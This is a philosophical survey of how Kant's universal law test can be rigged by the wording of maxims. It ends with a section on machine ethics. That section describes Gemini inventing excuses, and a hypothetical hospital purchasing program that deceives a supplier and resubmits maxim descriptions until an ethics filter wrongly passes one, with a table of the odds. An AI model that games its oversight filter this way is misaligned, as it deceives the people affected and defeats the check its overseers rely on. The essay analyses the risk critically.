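This makes rigging easier. The man who lied to Flitcraft had to claim that he was acting on a maxim about Tuesdays in August, and O'Neill could answer that he would also have lied on a Wednesday. On the Any-Permissible-Maxim Reading, her answer is irrelevant. He can admit that the date meant nothing to him, because someone else could have made the same promise on a maxim that mentioned it. Parfit argues that there is a possible maxim of this kind for every wrong act.

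Hoesch and Sticker reject the demand for very general maxims and instead require that a permissible maxim contain only morally relevant properties, though not necessarily all of them. The thief must therefore leave the woman's dress, fruit and book out of his maxim. Hoesch and Sticker think that no maxim he can will as a law will then allow him to take the wallet.

The condition also deals with the sincere eccentric, who was a problem for O'Neill. He really is guided by the strawberries, but they are morally irrelevant, so his maxim is impermissible and cannot excuse his theft or anybody else's.

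Hoesch and Sticker know that they need an account of moral relevance, and they say that a property is relevant if it affects our reasons for wanting some state of affairs to come about. For example, when someone stands to benefit, it matters how badly off she is and whether others need the benefit more, but not whether she is black or white. We can have such reasons before we apply Kant's formula, but duties arise only afterwards.

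This account is less circular than Herman's proposal. To describe the promise to Flitcraft correctly, we need to know that losing the money is bad for a lender, but we don't need to know beforehand that deceiving him requires a justification. The account still relies on a view about what people have reason to want, and the persecutor of heretics has his own view about that. Hoesch and Sticker accept that the formula cannot work without a view of this kind, since it depends on what we can rationally will.

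They discuss an odd consequence of their condition. Suppose a woman resolves to help people in urgent need when it is easy for her *and the moon orbits the earth*. Since the moon always does, she will help everyone she would have helped without the extra clause. But her maxim is impermissible under their condition because it contains an irrelevant property. They reply that we would have reason to doubt how deeply she cares about others. Even if this verdict is too harsh on her maxim, it does not affect what she may do, because she could help the same people on a maxim that leaves out the moon.

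### Leaving out the trigger

If a maxim need not contain every relevant property, it might leave out the most important one. In Hoesch and Sticker's example, I am pointing a gun at you, and my maxim is to move my finger whenever I am in the mood. The maxim leaves out the fact that moving my finger will kill you. They answer that it fails the test because it is so general. If everyone acted on it, people with guns would move their fingers too, and I would be in constant danger of being shot.

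This answer applies to Kant's borrower when he leaves his inability to repay out of his maxim. We should ask whether he means to borrow on a promise *no matter what*. If he does, his maxim covers people who cannot repay, and he would have to will that they borrow from him too. If he means to do so only when nothing else of moral importance is at stake, his maxim does not apply to this loan, because his inability to repay is morally important. Either way, the maxim does not excuse him. This is the best reply so far to rigging by omission.

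The reply is less effective when the omitted fact is rare. Suppose the hired man who notices that somebody has poisoned the water, but goes on pumping, acts on the maxim "When the cistern is low, I will pump water, no matter what is in it." Suppose also that 50,000 households employ men with this maxim, and that once in ten years one of these men pumps water he knows is poisoned. A household's chance of being poisoned in this way is then 1 in 500,000 a year. Many people would accept that risk in return for running water. If they can rationally will the maxim, it is permissible for the man to pump the poisoned water.

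A defender can object that nobody has to accept this risk. If the men made an exception for poisoned water, the households would have just as much drinking water without the danger, so willing the cruder maxim would be irrational. But then a maxim passes only if no further exception would improve it, and the more exceptions we add, the closer we come to the full description that Hoesch and Sticker wanted to avoid.

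They see a similar danger and reply that we can stop adding exceptions early. A person can resolve to keep promises even when this slightly disadvantages someone else, as long as nothing further is at stake. Her maxim shows that a policy can guide someone in many situations without fully describing any of them. But the man at the pump can still appeal to the cruder maxim if that maxim passes.

A maxim of making one's friends happy might permit killing if it has no exceptions, so Hoesch and Sticker add a condition that protects people's physical integrity. The amended maxim still seems to permit lying to friends to please them. They suspect that we could not will a world full of such lies, because friendship depends on trust, but they leave the question open. They think some of these problems come from the universalization test itself, however we understand the relation between maxims and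 acts.

### What the egoist has to do

In *Obligatory Actions, Obligatory Maxims*, Kahn (2020) argues that recent attempts to answer the Mixed Maxims Objection fail. He thinks Kantians have also failed to show how the formula can pick out *obligatory* maxims, which makes matters worse.

The egoist's debt shows why obligation is harder to establish than permission. He must repay the £500, but the Any-Permissible-Maxim Reading gives conditions for permission. We could extend it by saying that an act is obligatory if not doing it would be impermissible. One suitable maxim that passes is enough to prove that he may repay, but to prove that he must, we have to show that *every* suitable maxim on which he might keep the money fails. Showing that his own maxim fails is not enough, because he could keep the money for some other reason, such as to buy medicine for his daughter or because his neighbour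 had told him that there was no hurry.

Obligatory maxims raise a different problem, because a maxim's failure doesn't make its opposite obligatory. If the maxim of never helping anyone fails, nobody may adopt it, but a man might still have no policy about helping at all. A Kantian needs a further argument to show that he has a duty to adopt a maxim of helping.

Remarks in the *Metaphysics of Morals* inspired Kahn's own answer. He uses the universal law formula to determine the moral status of action tokens, action types and maxims. An action token is a particular act, such as handing over £500 on Friday, and an action type is a kind of act, such as repaying a debt. If tokens and types can differ in moral status from the maxim, the egoist's repayment can be obligatory even though his maxim is forbidden, and lines 4 and 5 of Parfit's argument no longer conflict.

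In the same book, Kant gives this difference a name on each side. He calls an act's agreement with the law of duty its legality, and its maxim's agreement with the law its morality. The egoist's repayment has legality but no morality. These terms let us state both results, but we also need a procedure to determine whether an act has legality, and the universal law formula mentions only maxims.

Kahn (2024) later argues in *Individual Maxim Tokens, not Abstract Maxim Types* that we should apply the categorical imperative to individual maxim tokens. If two borrowers each adopt the maxim of false promising, there are two tokens of one type, and we should judge each adoption rather than the maxim in the abstract. He bases this on the wording of the imperative and on considerations about autonomy, and he contrasts it with Rawls's view. Judging tokens does not by itself help with mixed maxims,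 because even if we look only at what the egoist adopts on Friday, it is still the maxim of doing whatever is best for himself.

Dunn instead applies the distinction between types and tokens to acts. On this account, practical reason determines the moral status of a type of act, and practical judgement picks out a particular act of that type. The egoist might conclude by reason that he should repay his debts, and by judgement that he should take £500 next door on Friday. But a particular act belongs to many types. If the neighbour has said he will spend the money on a gun to shoot his wife, the egoist would be both repaying a debt and arming a murderer, so he again needs to know which description matters.

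### The cost of insisting on the actual maxim

O'Neill's requirement that we test the maxim an agent really acts on guards well against invented details. But if we also say that an act is permissible only when that maxim passes, we condemn the egoist for paying his debts. The table compares this rule with the other proposals, on the assumption that the test condemns ordinary theft and false promising.

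| Rule for judging the act | The egoist repays his debt | A sincere eccentric steals the wallet | A man lies to Flitcraft and cites the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's actual maxim must pass | Wrong | Permissible | Wrong |
| Some possible maxim must pass | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| Some possible maxim with only relevant properties must pass | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong |
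| A full description with all and only relevant properties must pass | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong |

The rule about actual maxims goes wrong in two of the three cases. It also becomes harder to apply to acts as we look deeper into the agent's motives. O'Neill later took maxims to be underlying intentions, and the more general an intention is, the more varied the acts that carry it out. Kleingeld gives the convenience killer a broader maxim, that of putting his own interests first, which has the same drawback. This maxim makes the killing easier to condemn, but he also acts on it when he buys an umbrella.

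Someone who accepts O'Neill's requirement can avoid these results by using it only to judge the agent's policy and using Hoesch and Sticker's modified reading to judge the act. On this approach, the egoist may repay the money but should stop living by his maxim. The two judgements fit together well, but knowing his actual maxim no longer helps to stop a rigged description from excusing an act, so only the restriction to morally relevant properties prevents this.

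## Taking relevance from another principle, or replacing the test

If a maxim may contain only morally relevant properties, we need a way to identify those properties. Several philosophers no longer expect the universal law test to help with this. Some rely on another of Kant's principles instead and give the test a smaller role. Others rebuild the test, hoping that the choice of description will matter less.

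### A criterion and a procedure

Timmons starts from a distinction utilitarians often make between a criterion, which states what makes acts right or wrong, and a decision procedure, which people can use to work out what to do. The correct criterion may not be the best decision procedure. Suppose an act is right if it produces the most happiness, but people calculate happiness so badly that they would produce more of it by looking after themselves. They should then use a selfish procedure, although the criterion is utilitarian.

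Timmons argues that in Kant's ethics the humanity formula is the criterion and the universal law test is the procedure. On his reading, an act is right or wrong because of how it affects humanity. Humanity here means our capacity to set ends and act for reasons, together with the parts of human nature that support this capacity, such as the drives that keep us alive, our wish to be other people's equals and our ability to act out of respect for the moral law.

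A maxim should therefore mention all and only the facts that bear on humanity. Kant's *Metaphysics of Morals* identifies some of these facts, because its system of duties classifies acts under descriptions such as lying, servility and ingratitude. Other facts matter only in particular cases. For example, a person's age is usually irrelevant, but it matters when Kant asks whether one should economise in youth or only in old age.

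Timmons quotes David Lyons's remark that the utility of an act does not depend on how anyone describes it. The same could be true of an act's effect on humanity. The thief who robs Parfit's woman in white takes something she was entitled to decide about, whether or not our description of the theft mentions her strawberries. If we can apply the humanity formula directly to the theft, we do not have to choose a description first, and we can use the result to write the maxim.

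### The murderer at the door

Suppose a man asks you where your friend is, and you know that he means to kill her. The first step is to find the facts that are relevant to humanity. One is that you would be lying to him, because a lie interferes with his ability to decide for himself. Another is that the lie would save your friend, who cannot pursue any ends if she is dead. The colour of his coat is not relevant. Your maxim is therefore "When a would-be murderer asks me where his victim is, I will lie, in order to save her."

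The second step is to test this maxim. Timmons, who words it almost identically, says only that "presumably" it can be universalized. On the practical reading this is doubtful, because murderers would come to expect the lie, as the police would with Parfit's German civilian. The lie might still work on a murderer who thinks he has hidden his purpose, but then your duty would depend on how well murderers hide their intentions, which is strange.

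Timmons accepts that we can reach justified conclusions from the humanity formula alone, so he has to explain why we should also use the universal law test. One of his reasons is that people like to make exceptions for themselves, and imagining everyone acting on their maxim helps them notice when they do. This is convincing, because the landlord who paints over the damp may persuade himself that a coat of paint shows no disrespect to his visitors, but he will find it harder to accept that every landlord may do the same to him when he is looking for a flat.

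Timmons also thinks that the test helps when moral considerations conflict, by letting us judge them from an impartial point of view. The murderer's case does not support this. You need to know whether saving a life justifies a deception, but on the practical reading you learn only whether the deception would keep working.

The two parts of the theory can also conflict. Timmons claims that the test, correctly applied to a maxim that contains all the relevant facts, is an infallible indicator of whether an act is right. But the man who kills from hatred can state every relevant fact in his maxim, including the killing, and the maxim still passes on the practical reading, though his act is plainly wrong by the humanity formula. Timmons could avoid this conflict by adopting a reading like Herman's, on which every rational will must demand respect for its own agency. His short account of how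 the formulas are connected suggests such a reading, since he thinks the test makes us view an act in terms of its bearing on rational agency, but he admits that he has not worked out the connection in detail.

The proposal deals well with rigged maxims. Timmons lets an agent qualify a maxim only with morally relevant details, which excludes Flitcraft's name and the date. He accepts that maxims then have moral content before anyone tests them. Following the philosopher R. M. Hare, he thinks that calling a feature relevant already relies on a moral principle, and that it is a mistake to look for a neutral way to pick out such features. He gives up the hope of getting moral conclusions from a purely formal test, which he thinks has distracted interpreters from the humanity formula.

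Marcus Singer, an earlier critic, called the humanity formula useless because he thought we say an act treats someone merely as a means only when we have already judged it wrong on other grounds. Timmons can cite the duties in the *Metaphysics of Morals* as evidence that the formula has content of its own. That content is enough to show that both the lie and the friend's life belong in your maxim, but not to settle which should prevail.

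### Wood's demotion of the universal law formula

Allen Wood sees less reason to rescue the test. The *Review of Kant's Ethical Thought by Allen Wood* (2010) reports that he agrees with Kant's critics that an adequate universalizability test needs moral input from elsewhere. A better account of maxims would not supply that input. In a passage that Vaccarino Bremner quotes, Wood observes that we can describe our intentions "not artificially but quite accurately" in greater or lesser detail. So even an honest agent has several maxims to choose from.

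On Wood's reading, Kant's ethics rests on the unconditional value of humanity and the equal dignity of all persons. We fully see what this requires only in the idea of a realm of ends, a community in which everyone is an end and people's purposes fit together. The universal law formula is an early and incomplete statement of the principle, so its failures do not refute the ethics Kant built on the later formulas. Wood can say that the tennis player wrongs nobody by playing on Sunday morning, and that a liar fails to respect Flitcraft whichever day he visits.

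The later formulas also avoid some errors unrelated to how maxims are described. Forschler suggests that the humanity formula often gives better results because it requires us to respect people in the world as it is, not merely to act in ways that would respect them if everyone acted as we do. The Englishman who drives on the left in Calais endangers the drivers coming towards him, and we can condemn him for that without imagining a world in which they drive on the left too.

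Kant's texts give Wood some support. According to Timmons, Kant derives nearly all the duties of virtue in the *Metaphysics of Morals* from the idea of humanity as an end, with the notable exception of the duty to help others. Kant also says in the *Groundwork* that the universal law formula gives the form of a good maxim, the humanity formula its matter, and the kingdom (or realm) of ends its complete determination. If he is right, the universal law formula alone does not fully specify a good maxim.

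But Kant also says that the formulas are fundamentally the same, and that we do better to use the universal law formula when judging what to do. *On the Singularity of the Categorical Imperative* argues, against Wood among others, that there is only one categorical imperative and that the universal law formula is its purest expression. It concedes that Kant gives at least five reformulations, several of which seem to add new requirements, and that he does little to show they are equivalent. If its conclusion is right, Wood cannot treat the counterexamples as problems with a preliminary statement.

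The later formulas have difficulties too. The gangster who pays for his coffee treats the woman who sells it merely as a means, yet it is permissible for him to pay. Forschler objects to the kingdom of ends because it requires us to act as if people's purposes were already in harmony. A pacifist who does this among violent people may get his neighbours killed. Wood has therefore moved the question of relevance from the wording of a maxim to the meaning of dignity. This is an improvement, because strawberries have no bearing on anybody's dignity, but we still need judgement to decide what does.

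### Principles that do not cover every case

Timmons and Wood both accept that the universal law test is not sufficient on its own. Irina Schumski (2017), in *The Problem of Relevant Descriptions and the Scope of Moral Principles*, thinks the problem arises because most interpreters assume that, for Kant, a principle is universal if and only if it holds for *every* act of the type it specifies.

This assumption causes trouble with ordinary promises. A woman has promised to meet a friend at noon, and on the way she sees a child drowning. If "keep your promises" has to hold for every promise, it requires her to walk on. To avoid this, we can add an exception for emergencies, but then we need another for promises obtained by threats, and so on. We can write these exceptions only if we can already tell which facts matter.

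Schumski calls this ability moral sensibility. Kant's formula seems to need an account of it, but the account must not make the formula superfluous. Schumski argues that nobody can meet both demands. The case of the murderer illustrates the difficulty, because once we had found the relevant facts and decided how much they mattered, we no longer needed the test.

Schumski therefore rejects the assumption about scope and proposes regarding the universal law formula itself as Kant's account of moral sensibility. On this reading, nobody has to prepare a description before applying the formula, because noticing what matters is already part of using it.

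A comparison from another debate helps explain how a principle could be universal without holding in every case. *Moral Principles as Generics* (2023) argues that moral principles are generalizations like "Tigers are striped", which remains true if one tiger is born without stripes. If "lying is wrong" works the same way, a permissible lie to a murderer does not refute it, and the principle does not need to spell out that exception. The paper adds that such principles are not suited to determining the moral status of particular acts.

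This would also be the main drawback of Schumski's proposal if she understood principles in that way. We can work out what would happen to lending if the law is that everyone short of money makes false promises. But if the law is only that people *generally* do so, we cannot say how many lenders would be deceived, and the contradiction becomes vague. We would then have to give up the step-by-step procedure that interpreters take from O'Neill and Rawls.

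Schumski is diagnosing a theoretical problem, so it may be unfair to expect a new method from her, but the problem is also practical. The planter who regards a runaway slave as missing property believes that he sees what matters. If moral sensibility consists in using Kant's formula, he must be using it badly, and we would like to show him where he goes wrong. Merging the formula with moral sensibility explains why the formula needs no supplement, but it gives him no independent way to check his judgment.

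### What everyone could rationally will

Parfit's solution is to revise the formula in two ways, which he describes in *Responses*. He drops maxims in the sense that covers policies, because of the Mixed Maxims Objection. He also asks what *all* of us could rationally will, whereas Kant asked what *each* of us could. The new formula is that everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will. To judge an act, we take its morally relevant description and ask whether these principles permit acts of that kind.

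Parfit thinks Kant assumed that it would make no difference whether we ask what each person could will or what everyone could will. But it makes a great difference when a man treats women as inferior or the rich give nothing to the poor. The man could will that all men do the same, and the rich could will that all rich people do the same, but the women and the poor could not. Rewording the maxim did not help in these cases, but Parfit's formula does, because it takes account of what the people who would suffer could will.

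The change also prevents anyone from rigging the test by narrowing a maxim's description. However narrow the whimsical kleptomaniac's description is, even if it includes the strawberries, it still covers the woman he robs, and she has no good reason to accept a principle that lets him take her wallet on a whim.

Rigging by omission is harder to prevent. Everyone could accept a principle that permits a hired man to pump water when the cistern is low, as long as poisonings are rare. To condemn a man who pumps water he knows is poisoned, we must require his description to include the poison. Parfit's requirement of a morally relevant description does this, but the formula presupposes such a description rather than supplying one.

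The test has to rely on Parfit's theory of reasons. He thinks people have partial reasons, which concern themselves and those close to them, and impartial reasons, which concern what would be best for everyone. In an example from *On What Matters*, an earthquake has trapped two strangers, White and Grey, and a rescuer can save either White's life or Grey's leg. Grey could rationally choose to save her own leg or to save White, whose loss would be much greater. White has no sufficient reason to die to save Grey's leg, so saving White is the only choice that both could rationally accept.

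Parfit uses this example in a discussion of consent, but it also illustrates his argument about principles. When people's interests conflict, the principles that everyone could will are likely to be the impartially best ones. Parfit concludes that the revised formula supports rule consequentialism, roughly the view that we should follow the principles whose general acceptance would make things go best.

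Simon Kirchin complains that Parfit throws away too much of what is distinctive in familiar moral theories. Parfit replies that many Kantians had regretfully concluded that the universal law formula could not be made to work, but that it can work with his two revisions. He does not claim that we must accept the result, and says we could justifiably reject it if it conflicted too often with our intuitions.

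This is a reasonable defence of the new formula, but Kirchin is right that the loss is large. Kant's borrower could find the contradiction by comparing two things he willed. Under Parfit's formula, he has to work out what his lender has reason to accept, and his wrongdoing no longer consists in a conflict within his own will. Parfit, like Hoesch and Sticker, makes relevance a question for the theory of reasons. But he needs an answer less often, since the victim's reasons count against a rigged principle even when its details are irrelevant.

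### Like verdicts in like cases

Parfit still asks what would happen if everyone accepted a principle. Forschler thinks both Kantians and rule utilitarians are mistaken to ask this. Absolute pacifism would bring peace if everyone accepted it, but so would a principle of using violence only against attackers, because nobody would attack first. The two principles would therefore have equally good results if universally accepted, even though in the actual world a pacifist may have to let an attacker kill a child.

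Forschler would replace Kant's formula with a requirement based on *supervenience*. Moral facts supervene on other facts if two acts cannot differ morally without differing in some other way. So if I judge that my purpose and circumstances justify what I do, I must judge that they would justify anyone else in doing the same. Forschler thinks Kant began with this requirement and accidentally replaced it when he stated the universal law formula at 4:421.

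A little notation shows the difference. Let Mx mean that x follows maxim M, let W mean that I will something, and let (x) mean "for every x":

- **Kant's requirement** is that I can will W(x)Mx, where x ranges over the people in one world. I will that they all follow M together.
- **Forschler's requirement** is that I can will (x)WMx, where x ranges over all possible agents in all possible worlds. For each agent, I will that he or she follow M, whatever other people are doing.

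Forschler calls Kant's requirement heteronomous (Kant's term for willing that depends on an outside condition) because it assumes that everyone else will follow the maxim, which is hardly ever true. The left-hand driver's maxim passes Kant's test because he can will that everyone drive on the left, but it fails Forschler's because he cannot rationally will that somebody do so in France.

Any maxim that fails Kant's test also fails Forschler's, because the world where everyone follows M is one of the possible worlds. His replacement can therefore remove false positives but not false negatives. Forschler expects agents to deal with false negatives by adding sensible qualifications, as the tennis player does when he resolves to play if a court is free. The toy-train collector found no such simple qualification, and the stricter test does not help him.

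The stricter test does deal with maxims that omit relevant facts. If the man at the pump proposes to pump water whenever the cistern is low, he must be able to will this in every situation that fits the description, including one where the water is poisoned and he is about to drink it. He cannot, so the test itself requires him to add a condition about poison.

Added details are harder to deal with. If every possible situation counts, the kleptomaniac has to consider being the woman in white, and his maxim fails however rare that situation is. But nearly every maxim goes wrong in some possible situation. If the pharmacist has mislabelled the bottle, the nurse who acts on her maxim of giving the prescribed medicine kills her patient, so her maxim would also fail if one bad case were enough.

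Forschler can answer this by replacing impossibility with probability. On his view, it is irrational to will that others follow a maxim to the extent that this makes us less likely to achieve our rational ends. The nurse's maxim then passes, because wrong labels are rare. The maxim of killing when one rolls six sixes does badly, because each person who adopts it makes everyone a little less safe. But women who wear white and eat strawberries over the last page of Spinoza are rarer than wrong labels, so if the kleptomaniac considers only his own chances, he has almost nothing to fear from others adopting his maxim, and the Rarity Objection returns.

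To exclude him, Forschler has to count the victim's ends as well. Forschler does something like this when he distinguishes people who take an opportunity harmlessly from people who exploit others. The tennis player takes a court when one is free, and the borrower lies when a lender will believe him. Both can follow their maxims only while the opportunity lasts, and Forschler says that neither Herman nor Wood solved the problem of telling such maxims apart. His answer is that agents in general become more likely to achieve their rational ends when more people follow maxims like the tennis player's, and less likely when more people follow maxims like the borrower's. This difference is plausible, and it does not depend on any maxim being impossible as a universal law.

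It is also close to adding up benefits and harms. Stephen Engstrom, a Kantian, accuses consequentialists of an "attenuated conception of practical reasoning" when they bring such calculations into Kant's test. Forschler replies that Kantians themselves attenuate it by ignoring probability and relative harm. He allows that his requirement may turn Kantian ethics into a kind of consequentialism, but leaves the question open. He would keep Kant's ban on making exceptions of ourselves and give up the imagined world in which everyone acts alike.

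The ban is weak without some view about which differences matter. Forschler acknowledges that the abstract definition of supervenience does not specify which facts moral facts depend on. Hare excluded facts that essentially refer to individuals, which rules out Flitcraft's name. But a man could hold that anyone who dreamed of the sea last night may make a false promise today. If he applied this consistently to himself and everyone else, he would be treating like cases alike by his own idea of likeness. To show him that the dream is irrelevant, we have to point out that the lender's loss is what matters, and that the lender loses his money whatever the borrower dreamed.

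## When a machine writes the maxims it is tested on

Researchers in machine ethics try to build programs that make moral judgements. When they turn Kant's test into software, they also have to decide which details are relevant. Their programs can work out what follows from a maxim, but somebody has to write the maxim first. If a machine writes the maxim and also gains when the maxim passes, the agent with the best reason to rig the description is the one writing it.

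### Programs that apply the test

Kant's test appeals to programmers because it looks like a procedure. Powers (2005), in *Deontological Machine Ethics*, describes a machine that would sort actions into forbidden, permissible and obligatory by checking whether their maxims are consistent. He considers strengthening the check with subsidiary maxims and "buttressing" rules, and warns that such a test may be vacuous, forbidding only maxims that obviously contradict themselves. "I will make a false promise to get money" does not obviously contradict itself, so a machine finds the problem only if it also has information about how lenders react to lies.

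In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, first published in 2006, Powers (2011) compares three ways a machine might run the test. It might simply deduce actions from facts. It might use commonsense reasoning, in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion, or it might adjust its commitments until they fit together, much as people revise their beliefs.

In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) built a working version of the test in Isabelle, a program that finds and checks mathematical proofs. Singh added the universal law formula as an axiom to a logic of obligation. Each maxim includes its circumstances, act and goal, and the program tests it using Korsgaard's practical reading.

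The program distinguishes lies from jokes. Singh defines a lie as a false statement whose goal requires somebody to believe it, and assumes that nobody believes a statement if everyone utters it falsely. A lie would therefore fail to achieve its goal if everyone told it, so the program forbids lying. A joke can achieve its goal without anyone believing it, so the program permits joking.

The program also permits lying to the murderer at the door. Singh supplies assumptions about what the murderer would believe, but the proof doesn't use them because, according to a comment in it, they are too weak to produce a prohibition. This permission is fragile, since a program with very little information will also prohibit nothing.

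Singh checked the system against eight properties that a Kantian logic should have, such as never producing contradictory obligations. The system has all eight, while an earlier formalization by Moshe Kroy has two and the underlying logic has none. But none of the properties concerns rigged maxims. Singh also chose the properties and used them to guide development, so the result mainly confirms that the program does what Singh intended.

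Singh discusses rigging in a footnote about a man who resolves to lie for easy money whenever his name is John Doe. His maxim passes Kant's test but shouldn't, and Singh accepts that the system has no way to tell which circumstances are relevant. The formal definitions may be stricter. They treat a circumstance as true or false of a whole imagined world, not of one person, so if the circumstance holds, the law covers everybody, whatever their name. But this also makes a harmless maxim fail when the woman with the blood disorder refuses to give blood, because the corresponding law makes everyone refuse, including people without the disorder.

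To use the system in practice, someone would have to add a component that turns real situations into maxims. Singh imagines a military drone deciding whether to bomb a weapons factory to try to shorten the war. The factory stands beside a hospital, and the drone's maxim should include that fact. If the component leaves out the hospital, the proof will still be valid, but it will be about a different plan. Singh suggests that future programs might use rules of thumb for "moral closeness", or learn from data how to write maxims.

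### A logic without circumstances

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, deals with tailoring more drastically by leaving circumstances out of the maxim. Olson's maxims have only an action and a purpose, as in "I will make a false promise to Jan in order to have money to travel."

To turn this into a law, Olson replaces the names with variables. The agent and anyone named in the purpose become "every agent", and anyone named only in the action becomes "some agent". If Karli adopts the maxim about Jan, the law is:

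∀a₁ (Wills(a₁, HasTravelMoney(a₁)) → ∃a₂ Does(a₁, falsePromise(a₂)))

In words, the formula means that everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to somebody. This follows Perkins's ban on names by replacing a lie to Flitcraft with a lie to some lender.

The next step in the logic is to assume that Karli wills both her maxim and this law. Her maxim is permissible if and only if no contradiction follows from those two assumptions and the background facts. Three rules describe a rational will. If Karli wills something, she does not will its opposite. She also wills whatever follows from what she wills. Finally, when she acts for a purpose, she takes her action to be a cause of it.

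For the false promise, Olson supplies three facts:

- **Shared purpose:** someone other than Karli also wills to have travel money.
- **Need for belief:** a promise to repay gets someone travel money only if the other person believes it.
- **Fragile trust:** people believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones.

The proof runs as follows:

1. Karli wills the law, and someone else wants travel money, so she wills a world in which that person makes a false promise.
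2. By the fact about fragile trust, she wills a world in which nobody believes promises to repay.
3. By the fact about the need for belief, she wills that such promises, including her own to Jan, do not get anyone travel money.
4. In willing her maxim, she wills that her promise to Jan *does* get her travel money.
5. She therefore wills something and its opposite, which a rational will cannot do, so her maxim is impermissible.

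The first step seems to let a liar avoid the proof if her purpose is specific enough. Suppose Karli's purpose is to have money to travel to Lisbon and hear her cousin's choir on the first wet evening after Easter. Nobody else has this purpose, so the premise about a shared purpose is false and the proof cannot begin as Olson wrote it.

But this opening happens to be closed, because Olson states the fact about fragile trust to mean that a single false promise anywhere destroys all trust in promises. Karli's maxim includes a false promise of her own, so in willing it she wills a world in which nobody believes her. The contradiction follows without the other traveller, and even without the universal law. The logic therefore reaches the right verdict on her lie without relying on what would happen if everyone acted as she does.

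Because of the same fact, the logic also forbids honest borrowing. Suppose one person has made a false promise to repay a loan, as people certainly have. Then nobody believes such promises, and a woman who intends to repay cannot get money by promising. Her maxim therefore leads to the same contradiction as Karli's.

Olson recognises that promising survives occasional abuse, and cites Powers. The planned remedy is to add terms such as "few" and "most" to the logic, so that it could say people stop believing promises only when *most* borrowers lie. The honest borrower's maxim would then pass the test, and the result would depend on what happens when a maxim becomes a universal law. But Karli's maxim about her trip to Lisbon would also pass, because she would still be the only liar if everyone with her purpose lied.

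### Herons and collections of cells

Olson's proof about murder already has this weakness. Karli plans to murder Jan, a rival candidate, to be hired over her and hold the job securely. Olson assumes that some other person wills to be hired over Karli and hold the job. Under the universal law, that person murders Karli, so killing Jan does not make Karli's hold on the job secure, and the maxim fails.

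Now suppose Karli's purpose is to be hired over Jan, hold the job securely *and hang a picture of a heron in the office*. Jan wants the job but has no interest in herons. The law requires murder only from people who want all three, so nobody has to murder Karli. The contradiction disappears and the logic permits the killing. O'Neill could ask whether Karli would have killed Jan even without wanting to hang the picture, but Olson's logic takes the maxim as given.

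Olson defends the assumption about a rival by saying that Karli can never be completely certain that nobody shares her purpose. If that is enough, we may also assume that someone shares her taste in herons. But a rule that lets us assume whatever we cannot rule out would also condemn good acts. Olson's logic is supposed to permit a surgeon to cut a willing patient to save the patient's life. No surgeon can be completely certain that the operation will succeed, so the rule would let us assume that it fails, and the surgeon's maxim would then fail the test.

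Leaving circumstances out of maxims therefore moves the rigging into the purpose. It also removes wording that innocent people need. The tennis player can no longer resolve to play *when he finds a court free*, so he would have to put that condition into his action or purpose. Anyone who lets him do so must also decide whether Karli may put the heron into her action or purpose.

The action can be rigged as well. Olson admits that "karli destroys a collection of cells" is a true description of the murder, and that her maxim may pass under this description. The collection of cells appears only in the action, so in the law it becomes "some collection of cells". Under that law, everyone who wants to be hired over a rival must destroy some cells, which they can do by brushing their teeth. Olson's facts cover murder but not cells, so they give the program no basis for predicting that anyone will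 harm Karli.

We could add a fact stating that to destroy this collection of cells is to murder Jan, but someone would first have to recognise that the act described is murder. Olson presents the logic as working from non-moral background knowledge, without built-in moral intuition. The facts may be non-moral, but whoever enters the action as "murder" or "false promise" has already picked out its morally relevant features, which is the purpose of Herman's rules of moral salience. Olson accepts that choosing the right description probably requires some moral judgement, and plans to explore the solutions that Herman and O'Neill proposed.

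### Can a language model find the relevant facts?

Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, proposes using transformer models, the type of neural network behind current chatbots, for this job. A transformer processes the words of a text together, weighing how much each matters to the others. This lets it distinguish the meaning of "lies" in "Speak no lies" from its meaning in "He lies down". Sanwoolu compares this with Kant's account of judgement, in which a person brings a particular case under a general concept, and concludes that transformers have a functional equivalent of practical judgement and could therefore write maxims that take account of morally salient facts.

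The example supports a much smaller claim. To interpret "lies", a model has to know how English speakers use the word, and the next word usually shows which sense is meant. But to describe the landlord's plan, it has to recognize that a coat of paint will deceive his visitors, although nobody has mentioned deception. A model trained on a lot of human writing might well learn to do this, because people often discuss which details of an act matter. This training would be a kind of moral upbringing, and like the planter's, it could teach the wrong things.

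Sanwoolu also tried the idea on Gemini, Google's chatbot, in 2024. The question was about Harry, who "baked bread in an inefficient oven", and Gemini had to state his maxim and test it. It answered that Harry would use an inefficient oven even though it wastes energy, and that this maxim fails. When Sanwoolu asked for other possible maxims, it produced three more:

| Maxim | Gemini's verdict |
|---|---|
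| I will use whatever appliances I have, however inefficient | Likely fails |
| I will use this oven because I cannot afford a better one | Might pass or fail, depending on the framing |
| I will use it this once, but work towards a more sustainable solution | More likely to pass |

Sanwoolu thinks the maxim about affording a better oven simulates sensitivity to morally relevant facts. Harry's poverty would be relevant if he were poor, but nothing in the question indicated that he was, or that he intended to change his ways. Gemini made up both details, and the more excuses it gave Harry, the better his maxim did.

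The conversation is one example from one model, and later models may do better. To measure the ability, a researcher could give a model a few hundred situations in which people had already marked the relevant facts, then count how many it left out and how many it invented. The researcher should repeat the experiment with a reward for maxims that pass, because a model that is good at finding relevant facts can also identify which ones to leave out so that a maxim passes.

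Sanwoolu suggests training models by inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches someone act and infers what that person is trying to achieve. The system would watch a Kantian agent, such as a doctor who prescribes a drug only after checking that it will not harm the particular patient. But a doctor who fears a lawsuit makes the same checks, and an observer who sees only the prescriptions cannot tell which maxim to learn. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) distinguish what people happen to value from ethical principles that we can reasonably defend. We learn about the two in different ways, and watching people's behaviour is a way of learning what they value.

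### Three hundred tries

A person who wants to justify a lie might think of five or six descriptions of it before getting tired or ashamed. An optimizer, a system that searches for the option that scores best on a given measure, can go on to try many more.

Imagine that a hospital uses a program to buy supplies and scores it by the money it saves. The program could get a discount by telling a supplier about a cheaper offer that does not exist. Before it acts, it must submit a maxim to a filter, which applies the universal law test with any of the repairs we like. The filter wrongly passes 1% of descriptions of bad acts. When the filter rejects a description, the program writes another.

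If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* descriptions passes is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The table also shows a filter that is ten times better.

| Descriptions tried | Filter passes 1% | Filter passes 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

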